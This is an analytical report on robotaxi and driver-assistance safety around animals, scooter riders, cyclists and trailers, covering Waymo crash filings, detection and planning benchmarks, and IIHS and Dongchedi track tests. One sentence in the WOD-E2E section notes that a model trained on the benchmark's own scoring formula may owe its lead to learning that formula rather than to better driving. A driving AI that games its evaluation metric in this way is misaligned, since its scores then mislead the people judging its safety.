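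For Waymo's 50 million miles, the limit is 3/50, or 0.06 police-reportable scooter crashes per million miles, which is about one every 17 million miles. Human drivers in the IIHS study had about 0.05 police-reported crashes with cyclists per million miles, so Waymo's cars could hit scooter riders as often as human drivers hit cyclists and still have a record of zero.

The true uncertainty may be larger, because crashes in a fleet that shares its software aren't fully independent. In Phoenix, two Waymos hit the same towed pickup within minutes of each other. The count of zero also depends on the researchers' judgment of which crashes people would report to the police. They judged that six of the ten micromobility crashes in the full sample would not be reported.

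If Waymo's cars had still had no such crash by June 2026, after 271 million driverless miles, the limit would fall to about 0.01 per million miles. But the IIHS coding stops at the end of 2024, and Teoh and colleagues consider reading narratives by hand unsustainable as fleets grow.

### Why Waymo's own cyclist figures look better

Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars had 9 cyclist crashes that caused an injury, where the company would expect 65 from human drivers. That 86% reduction is statistically significant, unlike the IIHS ratio. For motorcycles, the figures are 8 against an expected 43. The comparison has no separate category for animals or scooters.

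The two analyses disagree about cyclists mostly because they use different crash rates for human drivers. Waymo's figure of 65 expected crashes is equivalent to 0.24 per million miles, nearly five times the IIHS figure, even though Waymo counts only crashes with injuries. The rates for Waymo's vehicles are closer, at 0.03 and 0.06 per million miles in the two analyses.

Waymo raises the human crash figure in two ways. It assumes that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, which increases the figure by almost half. It also uses data from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The IIHS researchers used data from whole urban areas, including suburbs.

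Weighting by district is reasonable, because a robotaxi working in a city centre meets more cyclists than an average car in the region. But Waymo has an interest in the result. On the IIHS baseline, human drivers would have had about 14 cyclist crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo had nine, but the difference could be due to chance.

### How many animals Waymo's cars have hit

Waymo vehicles hit animals in at least 18 crashes between August 2022 and mid-2026, according to individual filings in NHTSA's data. An advocacy count from late 2025 listed 14 collisions and five deaths up to that point. The filings support both numbers if duplicate filings are counted once.

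Fourteen of the strikes happened by the end of November 2025, and the filings for four of them record a death. The first animal killed was a dog that ran into a Phoenix street in August 2022, according to Platform Aeronaut. The others were the San Francisco dog in 2023, the animal in Tempe and KitKat. Waymo's filing on the Western Addition dog lists it only as injured, but its family later had it put down, according to Ghanamma's *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis ‘pet destroyers’* (2026), a repost of a Daily Mail article. That brings the known deaths to five, but there may be more, because other filings list an injury with no later outcome.

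Of the 14 collisions, three happened with a test driver on board, and in another the dog had apparently already been hit by a different vehicle. None of the filings establishes that the car failed to detect the animal.

Waymo publishes only its driverless mileage, so a rate should leave out crashes that happened with a test driver in the car. That removes four of the 18 strikes and leaves 14. The advocacy figure also happens to be 14, but it covers a different set of crashes. Waymo had driven 96 million driverless miles by June 2025, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker*, which is less authoritative than Waymo's own page. Subtracting this from 271.3 million gives about 175 million miles for the following 12 months.

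The ranges below are 95% Poisson intervals, the method Waymo uses for its own crash rates. They show how much a small count can vary by chance. For example, a count of seven is consistent with a true average between 2.8 and 14.4.

| Period | Driverless miles | Animal strikes | Strikes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through June 2025 | 96 million | 7 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.15) |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | 175 million | 7 | 0.04 (0.02 to 0.08) |
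| Whole period | 271 million | 14 | 0.05 (0.03 to 0.09) |

On these figures, a driverless Waymo hits an animal about once every 19 million miles, with a range of roughly 12 to 35 million. The lower rate after June 2025 could easily be due to chance.

The intervals don't account for missing reports. The Daily Mail article reports nine or more Waymo crashes involving animals between July 2025 and July 2026. The filings counted here include eight from that period, seven driverless and one with a test driver, so at least one crash may be missing. Using all nine would raise the rate for the second period to 0.05 per million, which changes little. Unnoticed strikes could raise the rate much more, but there is no way to estimate their number.

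### Human baselines for pets and deer

No good figure exists for how often human drivers hit pets. Drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes enough damage, and hitting a cat seldom causes that much. Police records therefore miss most pet strikes, while Waymo has to report the ones it knows about. Comparing the two directly would make human drivers appear to hit far fewer pets than they do.

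At one strike every 19 million miles, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years would have about a 3% chance of hitting an animal. That seems low for human drivers, though many of them also drive on rural roads at night.

A rough comparison suggests that human drivers in San Francisco kill more animals per mile than driverless Waymos do. The filings record two animals that died after driverless Waymos hit them in the city, KitKat and the Western Addition dog. Waymo drove 82 million driverless miles in the Bay Area through June 2026, which gives a rate of 0.024 deaths per million miles. The New York Times estimates that human drivers kill hundreds of animals a year in San Francisco. If the number is 300, they would have to drive about 12 billion miles a year in the city to match Waymo's rate. That is 15,000 miles for each of the city's roughly 800,000 residents, including children,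 and the actual total is almost certainly lower.

Two deaths are very weak evidence, however. At the upper end of the 95% interval, Waymo's rate would be 0.09 per million miles. Human drivers would match that rate if they drove about 3.4 billion miles a year, which is plausible for a city of this size. The estimate for human drivers may also include raccoons and other wild animals, which seldom appear in Waymo's filings.

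Deer strikes are easier to count because they often damage the car, so more of them lead to a police report or an insurance claim. But a national deer-strike rate would include many miles on rural highways, where robotaxis rarely drive, and Waymo advises against comparing its cars with national averages. The filings contain one deer strike in 271 million driverless miles, which is consistent with a true rate between almost zero and 0.02 per million miles.

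Naturalistic driving studies, in which researchers put cameras in ordinary people's cars, could fill part of the gap because they don't depend on drivers' reports. But they would need to be very large. If human drivers hit animals as rarely as Waymo appears to, a study would need nearly 200 million miles of driving to record ten strikes.

### Musk's "pet destroyers" charge

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made animal strikes part of the rivalry between the two companies in October 2026. On 3 October he announced that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin would run until 11 pm instead of 10 pm. Potter reported in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* that Musk wrote that the main obstacle to longer hours was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, such as grey kittens on grey tarmac.

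Soon afterwards, Elon Musk said in a livestreamed interview with a Tesla owners' group that Waymos "are like pet destroyers" and "do run over a lot of pets". Price (2026) covered the remarks for Fox Business on 12 October in *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’*. According to Ghanamma, Musk also claimed that Tesla had solved the problem and would release an update, but he gave no date or data.

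The Daily Mail article includes no response from Waymo. Abdullahi reports in *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* that when earlier animal deaths drew criticism, the company pointed to its "much lower rate of injury-causing collisions than human drivers". That rate measures injuries to people and doesn't cover pets.

Six of Waymo's nine or more animal crashes between July 2025 and July 2026 involved domestic animals. Tesla reported one animal crash in the same period, involving a robotaxi with a human supervisor. Tesla had the smaller fleet, but we can't calculate its crash rate without its mileage. Its rate would match Waymo's 0.05 crashes per million miles if its robotaxis had driven about 19 million miles. If they had driven only 2 million, Tesla's rate would be ten times Waymo's, but a single crash would still be too few to show which company is better,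 because the 95% interval would run from 0.01 to 2.8 per million miles and include Waymo's rate.

Operating hours also make the comparison harder. At least five of the eight Waymo strikes found for that period happened between 11 pm and 5 am, when Tesla's Austin service would presumably be closed even under its new hours. A company that keeps its cars off the road when animals are hardest to see should hit fewer of them, even if its software is no better at avoiding them.

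Tesla owners drive far more miles on Full Self-Driving (Supervised) than its robotaxis do, but crash reports from those miles don't show how often the cars hit pets. NHTSA has no monthly reporting category for driver assistance, so a supervised Tesla can kill a cat without the company having to report it. Waymos have killed pets, as Musk said, but their known strikes on domestic animals average about one per 21 million driverless miles. No public data show that Tesla's cars do better.

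### Near misses and takeovers

Near misses would give researchers far more events to study than crashes do, but the Standing General Order doesn't require companies to report near misses. NHTSA can still consider incidents without a crash when it looks for defects. Some crash filings describe how a car reacted to an animal. In Paradise Valley, Arizona, in May 2025, a cat entered a Waymo's lane, and the Waymo and an SUV then collided as well, according to Platform Aeronaut. If a car avoids the animal and another vehicle hits the car from behind, as happened in Phoenix that December, a search for animal strikes can miss the crash.

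Takeovers by safety drivers, known as disengagements, are another possible source of evidence. Wiacek separates out crashes in which the safety driver had deliberately switched off the ADS beforehand, and these include only one of the 21 impacts with a pedestrian or animal. But takeovers that prevent a crash never enter the crash data. Drivers also take over when the car would have handled the situation, so a raw count of disengagements would overstate the number of failures. This source is also shrinking, as cars without a safety driver rose from 5% of the light-vehicle crashes in Wiacek's data for 2021 to 89% in the first half of 2025.

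## Recognition benchmarks for rare road users

Crash records contain too few animals and scooter riders to show how well a system recognises them. A benchmark, a fixed set of labelled images or clips for testing models, can contain thousands and tests every model on the same ones. But most of the models tested are public and use camera images alone, so their scores are only indirect evidence about a robotaxi with lidar and radar.

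### How a benchmark scores a detector

People draw a box around each object in every image and label the object's type. To decide whether a detector's box matches one of these boxes, researchers divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together. This ratio, called intersection over union (IoU), is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for boxes that don't overlap.

Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 100 pixels wide, and the predicted box is the right size but 20 pixels to the left. The boxes share 80 of the 120 pixels of width they cover, so the IoU is 0.67. That counts as a match at the common threshold of 0.5, but not at a stricter 0.75. For a distant cat whose box is only 20 pixels wide, the same error leaves no overlap.

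The detection rate, which researchers call recall (unrelated to safety recalls), is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. Both change with the detector's confidence threshold.

Average precision (AP) avoids this by going through the boxes from the most to the least confident. With *N* real objects, it is

AP = (1 / *N*) Σ *P*(*k*) × *c*(*k*)

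where *P*(*k*) is the precision among the first *k* boxes, and *c*(*k*) is 1 if box *k* is correct and 0 if not. Say there are four dogs, and the detector's boxes are right, right, wrong and right, in order of confidence. It never finds the fourth dog. Its AP is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 0) / 4, or 0.69.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the average precision averaged across all object types, and often across several IoU thresholds. Benchmarks differ in their images, object types and thresholds, so their scores are not comparable.

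### How an overall score can hide a rare class

In this invented test, the detector finds 95% of all objects but only two of the 20 dogs:

| Type | Objects | Found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 6,000 | 5,820 | 97% |
| Pedestrian | 2,500 | 2,350 | 94% |
| Cyclist | 1,480 | 1,332 | 90% |
| Dog | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,504 | 95% |

Finding every dog would raise the overall rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

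Mean average precision (mAP) gives every type equal weight, so a failure on a rare type is easier to see, though less so as the number of types grows. For example, a detector with an average precision of 0.80 on each of nine common types and 0.15 on dogs has an mAP of 0.735. If a new version gains 0.02 on each common type but stops detecting dogs altogether, its mAP rises to 0.738.

In *The Long Tail of Autonomous Driving*, Mostipak compares two detectors. Faster R-CNN had a higher mAP than RetinaNet (0.396 against 0.381) but did worse on many of the rare classes. Mostipak works for Voxel51, which sells software for finding rare examples, and used that software's demonstration data. The comparison therefore shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens in driving.

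A type of road user that a benchmark leaves out can't affect the score. For instance, the nuScenes detection task excludes animals, so a detector that finds every dog scores no better on it than one that finds none.

### How rare the objects are in driving data

Mostipak counted 493,322 labels for cars, 1,072 for pushchairs and 49 for ambulances in the main part of nuScenes.

*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) covers much rarer objects. It combines 423,798 images from 11 existing driving datasets, including nuScenes, and annotators inspected every image for 90 rare classes. These include eight classes of live animal, seven kinds of trailer, wheelchairs and skateboards. The work took eight months, at more than a minute per image.

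The labels are public for 344,966 of the images. Mostipak counted about 125,000 traffic cones, 32 firefighters, 14 donkeys and 6 medical workers in these images. The donkeys appear in nine images. Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 images.

These counts describe the data, not the roads, and some of the images come from video, so one animal can appear several times.

Embacher and colleagues had people check every image because a dataset selected for unusual objects exaggerates how common those objects are and can miss the ones that are hard to spot. CODA (2022), an earlier dataset selected this way, has 1,500 images from three driving datasets. It is now mainly of historical interest, as early evidence that detectors trained on ordinary driving scenes do much worse on unfamiliar objects. Many newer models accept a written description instead of using a fixed list of categories,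 so a user can ask for a donkey even if the model has no "donkey" category.

### How well newer models find rare objects

In the SearchAD benchmark, a model receives a description such as "cow" and ranks about 79,000 test images by how well they match. Embacher and colleagues then calculate average precision from the ranking, with images in place of boxes. The best of the eight models they tested, NARADIO, averaged 14.27% across the 90 classes. Its results varied widely:

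| Search | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 59.1% |
| Deer | 40.9% |
| Sheep | 29.0% |
| Cow | 28.3% |
| Dog | 28.2% |
| Car trailer | 18.2% |
| Wheelchair | 5.7% |
| Horse | 4.8% |
| "Cityscooter" | 4.4% |
| Skateboard | 4.1% |
| Cat | 0.1% |
| Donkey | 0.1% |

A random ranking would score close to the share of images that contain the object, which is far below 1% for most of these classes. So 14% is much better than chance, but an engineer searching for examples would still have to discard many wrong images.

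Scores for the rarest classes are unstable. In a separate validation set, the score for the firefighter class seems to have depended on a single image. Three models ranked it first and scored 100%. Another scored 3.33%, the score for ranking the only correct image 30th. Someone browsing the results would have found the firefighters quickly with any of the four models.

Object size makes a large and more consistent difference. One model, BLIP2, scored 13.51% on the largest third of objects and 1.45% on the smallest third. The models also confused objects with pictures of them. When Embacher and colleagues searched the validation images for cows, all eight models returned at least one traffic sign with a cow on it in their top five results.

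A low search score doesn't mean a detector would miss the same object on the road. Searching is harder in one respect, because a few hundred lookalikes among 79,000 images can push the real cats far down the list. GroundingDINO is the only one of the eight models that is a detector that draws boxes. It averaged 5.25%, although its 11.87% for animals was second only to NARADIO's score.

The search results matter more for training, because engineers can't label an animal and train on it if they can't find it in their recordings. Training on SearchAD's own labels raised BLIP2's average from 9.14% to 12.06%.

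### E-scooter riders in MicroVision

For MicroVision, Rasch and Pai recorded streets and cycle paths in Gothenburg, Sweden, over a full year while walking, cycling and riding an e-scooter. The dataset has 8,706 images with 34,866 labelled objects of five types. They trained three detectors on 80% of the scenes, validated them on 10% and tested them on the remaining 10%. The table gives average precision on a scale from 0 to 1, and its last column covers only objects that look small in the image.

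| Type | Labelled objects | Faster R-CNN | YOLO11 | RF-DETR | RF-DETR, small objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-scooter rider | 5,091 | 0.789 | 0.865 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| Cyclist | 4,772 | 0.669 | 0.766 | 0.813 | 0.332 |
| E-scooter without a rider | 3,682 | 0.510 | 0.692 | 0.702 | 0.226 |
| Pedestrian | 17,032 | 0.499 | 0.597 | 0.629 | 0.438 |
| Bicycle without a rider | 4,289 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.597 | 0.233 |
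| All types | 34,866 | 0.580 | 0.687 | 0.726 | 0.346 |

All three detectors did best on e-scooter riders, which is encouraging given the worry that cars will mistake them for pedestrians. This suggests that riders are not especially hard to recognise when they have their own label and the training data contain thousands of them. The detectors did worse on pedestrians, probably because so many were small figures in the background.

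The scores for small objects are more relevant to cars. Rasch and Pai class an object as small if its box covers less than 96 × 96 pixels. If the camera's 1,920-pixel-wide image spans 90 degrees, a rider 1.8 metres tall and 0.6 metres wide becomes small at about 10 metres. A car travelling at 25 mph needs around 12 metres to stop, so almost any rider it could still stop for would count as small. Distant road users usually pose less immediate risk, as Rasch and Pai note, though this is truer for someone on a scooter than for a car. A car may have sharper cameras, which would increase the 10-metre distance.

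Rasch and Pai describe typical errors but don't count how often each type was mistaken for another. YOLO11 sometimes correctly recognised a pedestrian pushing a bicycle but added a second box for a cyclist who wasn't there. YOLO11 and RF-DETR both sometimes included a pedestrian's suitcase in the box, and RF-DETR occasionally got the type wrong in such cases. Parked bicycles and scooters were difficult because they hide one another in racks. Fallen or folded ones were also difficult, and the dataset contains few of them.

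Rasch and Pai calculated RF-DETR's mAP of 0.726 by averaging results over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, so it doesn't mean that the model missed 27% of the objects. The strictest thresholds are hard even for people to meet. When three annotators labelled the same images independently, their matching boxes had an average IoU of only 0.887. They also agreed less often on small objects than on large ones.

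Most of the images show one city in daylight and good weather, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a system recognizes scooter riders at night or in the rain.

### Why recognition scores don't give crash rates

The rate of crashes with dogs, for example, depends on how often a car meets a dog in its path, how often the system fails to respond properly, and how often that failure ends in a collision. A recognition benchmark provides evidence about only part of the second factor.

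Benchmarks such as MicroVision score each image separately, but a car records many images a second, and misses in consecutive images are not independent. A dog that is hard to see against a dark road in one image is usually hard to see in the next. Suppose a detector misses a dog in half of all images and the car records ten images a second. The chance of missing the dog for a full second would be about 0.1% if the misses were independent, but could be nearly 50% if they were strongly correlated. The score for single images can't be used to tell where in that range the detector falls.

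A system can also detect an object and still crash, as in Tempe and with the towed pickup in Phoenix. Many missed objects, however, are harmless. Two of SearchAD's donkeys are grazing beside the road, and missing them lowers a detector's score as much as missing a donkey standing in the lane.

Driving benchmarks address part of this problem by scoring the path that a model chooses.

### Waymo's dataset of unusual driving situations

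Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe a public Waymo dataset for testing end-to-end models in rare situations. Waymo's software had already labelled the company's driving logs with detected objects, their tracks and their predicted paths. The team searched these labels using rules for 11 groups of situations:

| Group | Examples of what the team looked for |
|---|---|
| Foreign object debris | Animals, large boxes, broken glass or metal in the road; flooding |
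| Special vehicles | Emergency vehicles that block the road or require the car to pull over |
| Cyclists | Cyclists losing control; groups of cyclists |
| Pedestrians | People who are hard to see or who behave unexpectedly |
| Cut-ins | Another road user cutting across the car's path |
| Intersections | Poor visibility, traffic violations, cable cars |
| Construction | Closed roads, workers directing traffic |
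| Multi-lane manoeuvres | Passing a blocked vehicle, merging on a freeway |
| Single-lane manoeuvres | Overtaking on a narrow road, open car doors |
| Spotlight | Particular rare objects, found with Google's Gemini model |
| Others | Anything that fits none of the above |

To estimate how common such situations are, Xu and colleagues applied their method to 6,391,012 miles of recent driving. The automated search selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving roughly 0.03% of the total, or one mile in 3,100. At that rate, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would cover about four such miles. This rate covers all the groups together, so animals alone are much rarer.

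The estimate is probably too low, because reviewers could remove scenes but not add ones the search had missed. The rules also relied on Waymo's perception software. If that software never detected a cat, the cat could not trigger the rule for animals, although the Gemini search might still have found it. None of the rules mentions towed vehicles or swinging trailers.

The public dataset contains 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each, or about 22 hours of driving. Intersections, debris and pedestrians are the largest groups. A model receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent movement and a simple instruction such as "go left", and has to plan the next five seconds.

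### How human raters score a planned path

For each scene, trained raters choose the moment when the car must make a decision, then three possible paths from there, at least one of them good. Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They can deduct more if a path has several faults.

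A model earns the points of a rated path by staying close to it. At 11 metres per second (25 mph) or more, its path must be within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways of the rated path after 3 seconds, and within 1.8 and 7.2 metres after 5 seconds. These limits are smaller at lower speeds. Outside them, the score falls to

*s* × 0.1^(*r* − 1)

where *s* is the rated path's score and *r* is the error divided by its limit, using whichever direction gives the larger result. For a path rated 10, an error 10% over the limit gives 7.9, and one 40% over gives about 4. The model gets the best score that any of the three paths allows, averaged over the two times, but never less than 4.

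This method accepts more than one reasonable response, such as braking for a dog or steering around it. A simpler measure, the average distance from the path the car actually took, would penalise one of them. But the limits are generous for an obstacle as small as a dog. At 25 mph, a planned stop 7 metres beyond the best-rated one can still get full marks, and the dog may be within those 7 metres. Because the minimum score is 4, even a path straight into the dog earns some points.

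The six 2025 entries that Xu and colleagues describe had close scores, from 7.543 to 7.986 out of 10, and Poutine's was the highest. Poutine's developers used the rating formula as the reward in training, so part of its lead may come from learning the formula rather than from driving better. As with mAP, one overall score can hide poor results in a single group, such as debris.

### nuReasoning and scenes that change how the car drives

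*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger dataset built from the logs of Motional, a robotaxi developer. It has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds from several US cities, including Las Vegas and Boston. An AI model first rated each scene's difficulty out of 10. Human experts then checked the scenes rated 5 or higher and confirmed about 82% of them.

A scene qualifies only if it contains an unusual object that changes what the vehicle does, for instance by making it brake, yield or change lanes. SearchAD's scene of grazing donkeys would not qualify unless the car had slowed for them.

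This rule keeps the benchmark focused on driving, but it may exclude the scenes in which perception failed completely. If a car's software missed a cat and the car drove past without reacting, the recorded behaviour would show no change and the scene would probably not qualify. Xu and colleagues' dataset could have a similar gap, since their raters looked for the moment when the vehicle had already begun to respond.

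Huang and colleagues score each planned path from 0 to 100 with the formula

score = *C* × *D* × (0.3*P* + 0.2*S* + 0.5*H*)

*C* measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and *D* measures whether it stays on the drivable road. *P* is progress along the route, *S* is smoothness, and *H* is similarity to the recorded vehicle's path. Because *C* and *D* multiply everything else, a model can't make up for a collision by driving smoothly.

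The team's own model, nuVLA, scored highest, at 73.09. It scored 64.98 when trained without explanations of the scenes and driving decisions. Two established end-to-end planners, DiffusionDrive and UniAD, scored 57.86 and 55.65 after training on the same dataset.

Most of nuVLA's lost points don't reflect dangerous driving. It scored about 96 for both avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but only 62 for similarity to the recorded path. If its paths had matched the recorded ones perfectly and nothing else had changed, its total would have been about 90. If each clip counts as either a collision or no collision, its collision score of 96.25 means the car caused a collision in about one of every 27 clips. The clips were chosen for their difficulty, so this is not its crash rate in ordinary driving.

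The benchmark also tests whether models can answer questions about a scene. After training on the dataset, the model Qwen3.5-9B correctly answered 93.3% of multiple-choice questions about the positions of objects, but when it had to predict an object's path over the next five seconds, its average error was within 1 metre in only 0.2% of cases. Models of this type write out coordinates as text, which may put them at a disadvantage against dedicated prediction software.

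Roadworks make up a large share of nuReasoning, so its overall score depends more on closed lanes than on animals or scooters. As in Waymo's dataset, the other road users repeat their recorded movements. If a model plans to brake earlier than the original vehicle did, a dog in the scene still runs the same way. The model also doesn't have to deal with the results of its own mistakes, because each test ends after a single five-second plan.

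## Track tests with animal, motorcycle and trailer targets

Unlike benchmarks built from recordings, track tests show whether a real car stops before hitting a physical target. Testers have published results for motorcycles, trailers, an imitation wild boar and pedestrians in reflective clothing.

The cars in these tests had human drivers and used either driver assistance or automatic emergency braking (AEB), so the results do not transfer directly to robotaxis. AEB acts only in the last second or two before a crash, whereas a robotaxi can slow down much earlier. The results do apply to many ordinary cars. Manufacturers now fit AEB to nearly all new US vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

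### What a track test controls

Track testers can choose the target, the speed and the light, and repeat a run. IIHS's *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Front Crash Prevention 2.0 Test Protocol* (2025) requires a dry, flat, straight road in daylight, with the sun at least 15 degrees above the horizon. The target is stationary, and nothing else may stand within 25 metres of it. The car must stay within 1 km/h of the chosen speed and within 20 centimetres of the lane's centre, and the driver must not touch the brake. Testers repeat each test combination until they have three valid runs.

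Because conditions are the same for every car, differences in results probably come from the car. But with only three runs, a system that fails 30% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of showing no failures. The controlled conditions also leave out much of what makes real roads difficult, such as rain, darkness, parked cars and moving targets. A stationary target is more like the deer that the Tesla hit in 2024 than a dog running out between parked cars.

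### Motorcycles and trailers in the IIHS tests

IIHS's original test used only a car target, at 12 and 25 mph. Those conditions matched less than 3% of the police-reported rear-end crashes that AEB might prevent, and by the end of 2022 every vehicle tested was earning the top rating.

IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023) describes two studies that showed gaps in the test. In one, five 2021–22 models approached 19 kinds of vehicle and dummy target on a track. The other used more than 160,000 police-reported crashes to compare crash rates for cars with and without AEB and collision warnings.

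| Vehicle ahead | Track runs in which the car gave a warning | Reduction in rear-end crashes on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Car | About 90% | 53% |
| Large truck or trailer | Under 80% | 38% |
| Motorcycle | About 70% | 41% |

The track figure for large vehicles also covers a school bus and a fire truck. The two studies measured different things in different cars, but both found that the systems worked best when the vehicle ahead was a car, which is some evidence that track results reflect what happens on roads. David Kidd, an IIHS scientist, said motorcycles are hard for cameras and radar to identify because they are small and narrow, while the dimensions of very large vehicles appear to confuse the software.

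The current test runs at 31, 37 and 43 mph. Testers place the car and motorcycle targets in the centre of the lane, then offset them by a quarter of the test vehicle's width. If a vehicle does not slow by at least 24 mph (39 km/h) on average in the 31 mph runs, testers measure only its warnings at the higher speeds.

The trailer is real and 16 metres long, so the test driver steers away before hitting it and IIHS scores only the warning. The vehicle earns points only if the warning comes at least 2.1 seconds before impact, which at 43 mph leaves about 41 metres. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² would still hit the trailer at about 20 mph, though braking at 9 m/s² would just avoid it. The test vehicle approaches the trailer from behind, so a good result does not show that it would recognise the side of a trailer crossing its path, as happened in the two fatal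 Florida crashes.

A vehicle's rating depends much more on how it performs with the motorcycle target than with the trailer. A vehicle can earn up to 24 points with the car target, 24 with the motorcycle and 6 with the trailer. It needs 49 of the 54 points for a "good" rating and 37 for "acceptable". With full marks for the car and trailer but none for the motorcycle, it would have 30 points and a "marginal" rating. If it never warned of the trailer but did everything else perfectly, it would have 48 points and an "acceptable" rating.

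### Pass rates since 2024

The share of passenger vehicles rated good or acceptable has risen quickly, according to IIHS (2024), IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) and IIHS (2026). The latest round, which IIHS (2026) published in October, covers the first commercial vehicles tested.

| Group | Vehicles tested | Good or acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Small SUVs, April 2024 | 10 | 3 (30%) |
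| Various models, February 2025 | 30 | 22 (73%) |
| All model-year 2025 vehicles tested | 85 | Over 70% |
| Model-year 2026 vehicles tested by March 2026 | Not stated | Over 77% |
| Cargo vans and work pickups, October 2026 | 11 | 2 (18%) |

Some of the early rise may come from the mix of vehicles, since the first round covered only small SUVs. The test gives manufacturers a reason to improve, but they can also tune their systems to the test's targets and speeds.

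In the February 2025 results, vehicles with a good rating stopped in every run with the car target and in most runs with the motorcycle. All the systems with an acceptable rating hit the motorcycle in the 43 mph tests, some at more than 25 mph. The seven vehicles with a poor rating hit it even in the 31 mph tests. Those seven warned in time in most runs with the car and trailer targets, so their performance with the motorcycle was the main reason they didn't get a better rating.

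A car with a good rating can still hit a motorcycle. The Subaru Forester, the only car rated good in the first round, slowed by an average of 30 mph in the 43 mph runs with the motorcycle, so it hit the target at around 13 mph.

In the October 2026 round, the Mercedes-Benz Sprinter 2500 van earned a good rating and the Chevrolet BrightDrop 400 an acceptable one. Two vehicles were rated marginal and seven poor, including two vans without AEB. Several vehicles neither warned the driver nor slowed in most of the motorcycle runs. Others braked well for both targets but lost points for late warnings, so a low rating does not always mean a vehicle failed to detect the motorcycle.

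IIHS also tested these vans and pickups with pedestrian dummies. Some detected a child-sized dummy at a distance, but it "disappeared" as they got closer. IIHS suggests that the child's height and the tall front ends may together be the cause, because the sensors sit near the rear-view mirror. If a camera is 2 metres above the road, and the front edge of the bonnet is 2 metres ahead of it and 1.3 metres high, the camera would lose sight of a cat 25 centimetres tall about 3 metres in front of the vehicle. Software that stores earlier detections could still brake, but these systems apparently did not do so reliably.

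### The boar and other hazards in Dongchedi's test

In July 2025, Dongchedi, a Chinese car website backed by the technology company ByteDance, published a much less controlled test. It closed a stretch of real motorway and ran 36 production cars with driver assistance switched on towards staged hazards. Visor's *Someone conducted the mother of all self-driving tech tests* gives the speed as around 120 km/h. Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) describes six scenarios:

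- the car ahead changes lanes suddenly and reveals a stopped car
- roadworks close the lane at short notice
- at night, a parked truck at some roadworks sticks out into the open lane
- an unlit car stands across two lanes at night, as if after a crash
- a car joins from a slip road and cuts across to the left lane
- a boar runs across the road.

The cars passed 44 of 183 motorway runs, or 24%, according to ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025). The truck at the roadworks was one of the easier hazards. *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (Luo, 2025) reports that 47% of cars avoided danger there. If nearly all 36 cars attempted that scenario, it accounted for about 17 of the 44 passes. Fifteen models passed none of their motorway runs.

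Only one car, a Tesla Model X, avoided the boar target. A few others slowed enough that the collision was minor, and a Mercedes C-Class broke its radar sensor. A Tesla Model 3 recognised the boar but did not slow down fast enough, so missed detection does not explain every failure.

Under the braking assumptions above, a car needs about 89 metres to stop from 120 km/h. If the boar entered the lane 50 metres ahead, a car that braked at once would still reach it at more than 80 km/h. The result therefore depends heavily on when the boar started to run. The Model X avoided the boar, so avoidance was possible in at least one run, but the low pass rate doesn't show how many cars failed to detect it. The boar was also a dummy, which may reflect radar differently from a living animal.

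Both Teslas, which use only cameras, passed five of the six motorway scenarios, more than any other car. A Leapmotor C10 with lidar drove into the back of a truck at night. These results are weak evidence about sensors, because the cars also differed in software, brakes and following distance, but they do show that lidar is not enough if the software uses it poorly.

Many cars swerved before they braked, sometimes towards traffic beside them, and so lost braking time. IIHS gives a car no credit for avoiding a target by steering into an occupied lane. Dongchedi's driver also often said the cars were following too closely.

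Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands* reports that Dongchedi's companion test in the city included pedestrians and two-wheelers. The 26 cars in that test passed 103 of 233 runs, or 44%. When a child dummy ran into the road, 58% stopped safely.

### Objections to Dongchedi's method

Each car had only one attempt at a scenario, so differences between models are unreliable. If all 36 cars had just a 3% chance of avoiding the boar, there would be a two-in-three chance of at least one success. The Model X may therefore have been lucky rather than better than the rest. The two Teslas failed different scenarios. Results also varied within Aito, a brand that uses Huawei's system. Its M9 passed three of six scenarios, the M8 one of six and the cheaper M7 two of five.

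Not every car attempted every scenario, contrary to Luo's report. The cars made 183 motorway runs, whereas a full set would have been 216. Some cars were too badly damaged to continue. In some of the harder scenarios, such as the aggressive merge, Dongchedi entered only each brand's best performer, which probably raised the pass rates.

Bloggers raised the more serious objection that speed and following distance varied between models. In the boar test, starting at 100 km/h instead of 120 would shorten the stopping distance from 89 metres to about 63. Some critics also alleged that testers had interfered with certain runs or that something had blocked a car's sensors. Others thought the hazards were too extreme to represent normal driving. Dongchedi maintained that the conditions were standardised and said the results applied only to these scenarios. It also complained that people had misused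 its videos to spread false claims, according to KrASIA's *Dongchedi defends assisted driving tests*.

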